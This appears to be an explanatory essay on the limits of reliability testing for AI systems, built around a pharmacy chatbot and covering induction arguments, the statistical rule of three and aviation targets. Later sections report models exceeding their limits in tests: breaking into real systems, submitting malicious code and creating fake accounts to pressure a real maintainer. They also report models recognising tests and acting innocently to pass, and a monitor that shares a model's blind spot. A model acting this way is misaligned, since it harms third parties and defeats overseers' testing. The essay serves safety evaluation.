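An AI can sometimes avoid the trade-off by giving less than full help. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. If the AI reveals everything, the defender wins half the time, the same as with no advice. If it reveals the situation only when this helps her, she wins three-quarters of the time. In other games, an AI that tries to help leaves the defender worse off, because the attacker anticipates its advice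 and changes his plan.

The AI could also find out who is asking. Companies already restrict some of their most capable models to approved users, and a chatbot could ask follow-up questions that an honest customer can answer more easily than an attacker. The pharmacy could require a login and check the customer's prescriptions before discussing a medicine. An attacker might still pose as an honest customer, so the protection depends on what the pharmacy can verify and how much effort it takes to pose as one.

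## How much reliability testing can establish

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^20, or 10^100, different prompts of 20 tokens, about the length of one sentence. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10^20 prompts, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years to get through them all.

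Without a formal proof, the pharmacy has to judge its chatbot from a small sample of messages. If the sample resembles the messages that customers send, the pharmacy can use statistics to work out exactly what it can infer about the chatbot's average behaviour. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that no sample could ever confirm that a model is aligned.

### Arvan's argument

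Arvan made roughly the following argument in Scientific American in January 2025 and in a longer paper in the journal AI & Society.

1. Users can give a model an endless number of prompts, and the model can end up in an endless number of situations.
2. Models are so complex that researchers can find out what one has learned only by observing it, whether they look at its outputs or at the activity inside the network.
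3. These observations cover a tiny part of the possible situations. For example, nobody has tested a model that really had power over humanity.
4. Any finite set of observations fits endlessly many functions. Some of them are aligned, and others match the aligned ones until some future condition arises and then misbehave.
5. So nobody can know which kind of function a model has learned until it is too late.

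He compares two functions a model might have learned, one that makes it always truthful and one that makes it truthful only until it takes control on 1 January 2026, after which it lies. All the evidence available before that date fitted both functions. That date has passed, but the comparison works equally well with a later one. The journal paper goes further, concluding that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment because misaligned functions vastly outnumber aligned ones.

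Arvan is wrong to call the number of possible prompts "uncountably large", since each prompt is a finite list of tokens from a finite vocabulary. The mistake hardly affects the argument, because even 10^100 prompts are far too many to test. The fourth step is correct, and it describes the same underdetermination that prevents anyone from working out a model's rule from its fine-tuning examples. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic illustration in the 1950s, when he defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before a chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

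### Bridges and pharmacists

The fifth step raises the problem of induction, which David Hume described in the eighteenth century. Past experience never logically guarantees anything about the future. A bridge that has carried lorries for forty years fits both the rule "carries lorries" and the rule "carries lorries until next March, then collapses". Likewise, a pharmacist's twenty years of honest work fit both "honest" and "honest until a chance comes to steal opioids unseen". If the existence of the second kind of rule makes it unreasonable to trust a model, it also makes it unreasonable to trust bridges and pharmacists.

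The argument also undermines Arvan's own proposal. He recommends controlling AI the way societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But any evidence that deterrence works on a model would also fit the function "respond to deterrence until strong enough to ignore it".

Smith (2026) argues in *The Guarantee Is a Chimera* that nobody can guarantee a person will never cross a red line, and that neural networks fail for the same reasons. This comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands a guarantee from a chatbot but not from a pharmacist who controls access to medicines.

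Arvan could answer that people trust bridges and pharmacists for reasons beyond their records. Engineers have a theory of steel that explains why load, rust and fatigue affect a bridge but the calendar date does not. People understand one another partly because they have similar needs and fears, and partly because they have dealt with so many other people. Neither reason applies easily to a language model. This is a fair answer, but Arvan would have to give up the claim of impossibility, because he would be conceding that a record together with a good theory can justify trust. The question would then be whether researchers have a good enough theory of how trained models behave.

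Gradient descent does not pick at random among the functions that fit its data, so counting those functions does not show which one it will find. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes this objection to a related claim, that AIs will probably scheme because schemers could have so many different goals. The paper describes an experiment with a network that sorts inputs into two classes. Many settings of the network's weights classify nearly all the training examples correctly but get fewer than 53 per cent of new examples right, which is little better than guessing. Gradient descent instead reached settings that were right on 98.5 per cent of new examples.

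That removes the support for Arvan's claim about probabilities, but it does not show that training finds the function its developers want, because the new examples in that experiment resembled the old ones. In another experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Both "get the coin" and "go right" had fitted the training, and gradient descent had produced the second, which is simpler.

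A rule with an arbitrary date in it is less worrying than the rule "go right". The weights would have to encode the exception, ordinary training doesn't reward it, and a model that never receives the date couldn't follow it. An exception that depends on whether misbehaviour would succeed is more natural. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. Testers cannot safely create such a situation, so they can only imitate one, and a model that recognised the imitation could behave well during the test.

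Copies of a model are also more likely than people to fail together. A pharmacy chain's 1,000 pharmacists will rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. But if the chain runs copies of one model in 1,000 shops, they all have the same weaknesses, and a message that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.

### The rule of three

The size of the input space hardly affects how accurately testing can estimate a model's average behaviour under present conditions. A random poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate for a country of 300 million people as for a city of 300,000. The accuracy depends on how many people the pollster samples and whether they are chosen at random.

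Suppose the chatbot breaks its rule with an unknown probability p on each message, and the pharmacy tests n messages independently. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The pharmacy wants the largest p for which a perfect test result would still happen at least 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

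According to the statistical rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the pharmacy can therefore state with that confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, all 3,000 tests would pass at most one time in twenty. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

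If 20,000 customers ask for a dose each year and the pharmacy will accept about one mistake a year, it needs 60,000 tests on dose requests without a failure. To support a failure rate below one in a billion, it would need three billion such tests. That can be feasible for short replies, because computers can run many copies of a model at once. At 1,000 replies a second, three billion tests would take about 35 days.

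Checking three billion replies is harder, because no human team could read them all and another model would have to judge them. If the judge wrongly flags 1 acceptable reply in 10,000, people will have to review 300,000 false alarms. If it misses a share m of the real failures, the bound weakens to 3/(n(1 − m)), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the number of tests required. The pharmacy would also have to restart the count after each repair, since further training produces a different model.

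Testers can overlook failures in other ways. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities, so a recorded success may not mean that the model did the task as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. In most of the 481 million transcripts,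 the model had no opportunity to break into anything, so dividing four by that total would not give a meaningful failure rate.

### Targets from aviation

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from aviation. Regulators in the United States and Europe require that each fault capable of destroying a large passenger aircraft be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one occurrence per billion flight hours. They derived this limit from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures had caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 such possible faults and divided that rate among them.

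By the rule of three, confirming that a fault is rare enough to meet the target would take three billion flight hours without that fault. It would take 1,000 aircraft, flying day and night, about 342 years to log those hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in the early 1990s that testing therefore cannot establish such a low failure rate for software.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a good record says about the future. Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing and, on a standard mathematical description of ignorance, nobody knew anything about its failure rate beforehand. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

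t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. The same formula applies to conversations. If the pharmacy's chatbot has handled a million messages without a mistake, and the pharmacy has no other information about it, the chance that it will handle the next million equally well is also about one half.

Aircraft makers meet the target partly through redundant design. Suppose two devices can each do a job, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. It is practical for engineers to test each device for 300,000 hours and then calculate the joint failure rate. For software, aviation standards prescribe how developers must write, review and test a program, but do not require them to demonstrate a failure rate.

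The calculation for two devices assumes that they fail independently, but software versions often don't. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students separately write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem difficult.

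AI developers also use several layers of protection, which engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether alignment techniques fail independently or together. If three safeguards each miss 1 per cent of harmful outputs independently, all three miss one in a million. But 1 per cent still get through if all three miss the same outputs, so they work no better than one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), researchers at AISI, give an example of shared failure in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 wrongly justified its actions in its written reasoning. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the same justification would have misled it.

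### Errors over long tasks

Agents need much higher reliability at each step than chatbots do, because one error can ruin a long task. If each step succeeds with probability r and failures are independent, the chance of completing k steps is r^k. At 99.9 per cent per step, an agent completes 1,000 steps without an error only about 37 per cent of the time:

0.999^1000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

To complete 99 per cent of such tasks, it would need to succeed at 99.999 per cent of its steps.

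The result changes greatly if failures are not independent. The same average of one failed step in 1,000 could mean exactly one failure in every task, so no task would succeed. It could also mean that one task in 1,000 fails at every step and the rest are perfect, so 99.9 per cent of tasks would succeed. Developers can therefore predict very little about whole tasks from a per-step rate alone, and have to test complete tasks or measure how the errors cluster.

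Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If the agent in the example repaired nine errors out of ten, only one step in 10,000 would end in a lasting failure, and it would complete about 90 per cent of its tasks. An agent can repair a program that fails to compile, but it can't take back an email it has already sent or restore a file it has deleted without a backup.

### Measured reliability in 2026

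Rabanser et al. and *Humanity's First Exam* mainly measured how consistently models complete tasks and answer questions correctly. For a pharmacy whose agent can place orders or write to suppliers, breaking rules matters more than getting answers wrong, and how often models break rules varies greatly from one to another.

In July 2026, AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and with some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 with Claude Mythos 5. That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 per cent. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created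 fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common this behaviour is. In each, a model works on a security challenge with a stated target, starting from a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it didn't, the main reason in its written reasoning.

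| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
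| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The scenarios make the forbidden route tempting, so these figures do not estimate how often the models attack in ordinary work. The two zeros also differ in meaning, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it met or expected obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. It might well go further where an attack is easier. By the rule of three, even a model that refused on principle in all 300 runs might still attack in up to 1 run in 100.

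Asking a model about its behaviour would have been a poor substitute for these tests. Long-running agents regularly replace their transcripts with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5's real attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise. With all 16 added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every simulated run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they had said that an attack would harm real people.

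### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three assumes that the test messages come from the same distribution as the messages the model will receive. Suppose 3,000 clean tests have limited the failure rate to 0.1 per cent on last summer's messages. In winter, 2 per cent of messages are about a new flu medicine that the tests never mentioned. In the worst case, the model fails on all of these, and its failure rate is

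0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

The summer tests were accurate for summer messages, but the possible failure rate is now 21 times as high. Testing more summer messages would hardly lower that rate, because nearly all of it comes from the new subject.

Attackers deliberately change the distribution of messages. Suppose the chatbot always fails on messages in a certain cipher, which make up 1 in 10,000 of the pharmacy's ordinary messages. A test of 3,000 ordinary messages has a 74 per cent chance of including none of these, and the pharmacy would then calculate an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, which is correct for ordinary customers. Once people share the trick online, the cipher might appear in one in ten messages from those who want to misuse the chatbot, and the chatbot would fail on all of them.

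The pharmacy can reduce the problem by testing each important kind of message separately, including rare ones, and by repeating the tests as its customers' messages change. Neither step covers a kind of message that nobody has thought of. Replaying recent conversations to a new model, as OpenAI does, at least keeps the tests close to current use.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each, and more testing of the same kind does not correct the error. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share q of them. Only the other tests say anything about its ordinary behaviour, so the bound becomes

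3/(n(1 − q))

If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests (q = 90 per cent), 3,000 tests without a failure let the pharmacy rule out only failure rates above 1 per cent, ten times the original bound. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on the failure rate.

There is good evidence that models sometimes recognise tests. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a campaigning document, cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which models recognised when they were being tested and acted innocently to pass tests they would otherwise have failed. In the simulated attacks, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45 per cent of its answers. The newer Claude models, which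 attacked much less often, recognised the test much more often.

The newer models may have behaved well because Anthropic trained them to respect limits better, or because they detected what the researchers were testing. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently attribute the good behaviour to better alignment. The table above shows that Mythos 5 has a serious problem, but it is therefore much weaker evidence that its successors do not have one.

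Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate of 32 per cent could be too high. But this belief does not safely excuse the behaviour, because it can be false. Mythos 5's reasoning described the maintainer as simulated during the July incident, when he was real. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation when it was connected to the internet.

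How easily a model can recognise a test depends on how much it can see. Agents can explore files, networks and accounts, any of which may reveal the test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent confined to a test environment had worked out the institute's name, the identity of a staff member and a timeline of some of its research, even though the institute had taken precautions to prevent this. The pharmacy's chatbot, by contrast, receives only short messages. If staff take their test messages from real ones and send them through the same website at ordinary times of day, the model has almost no way to tell them apart.
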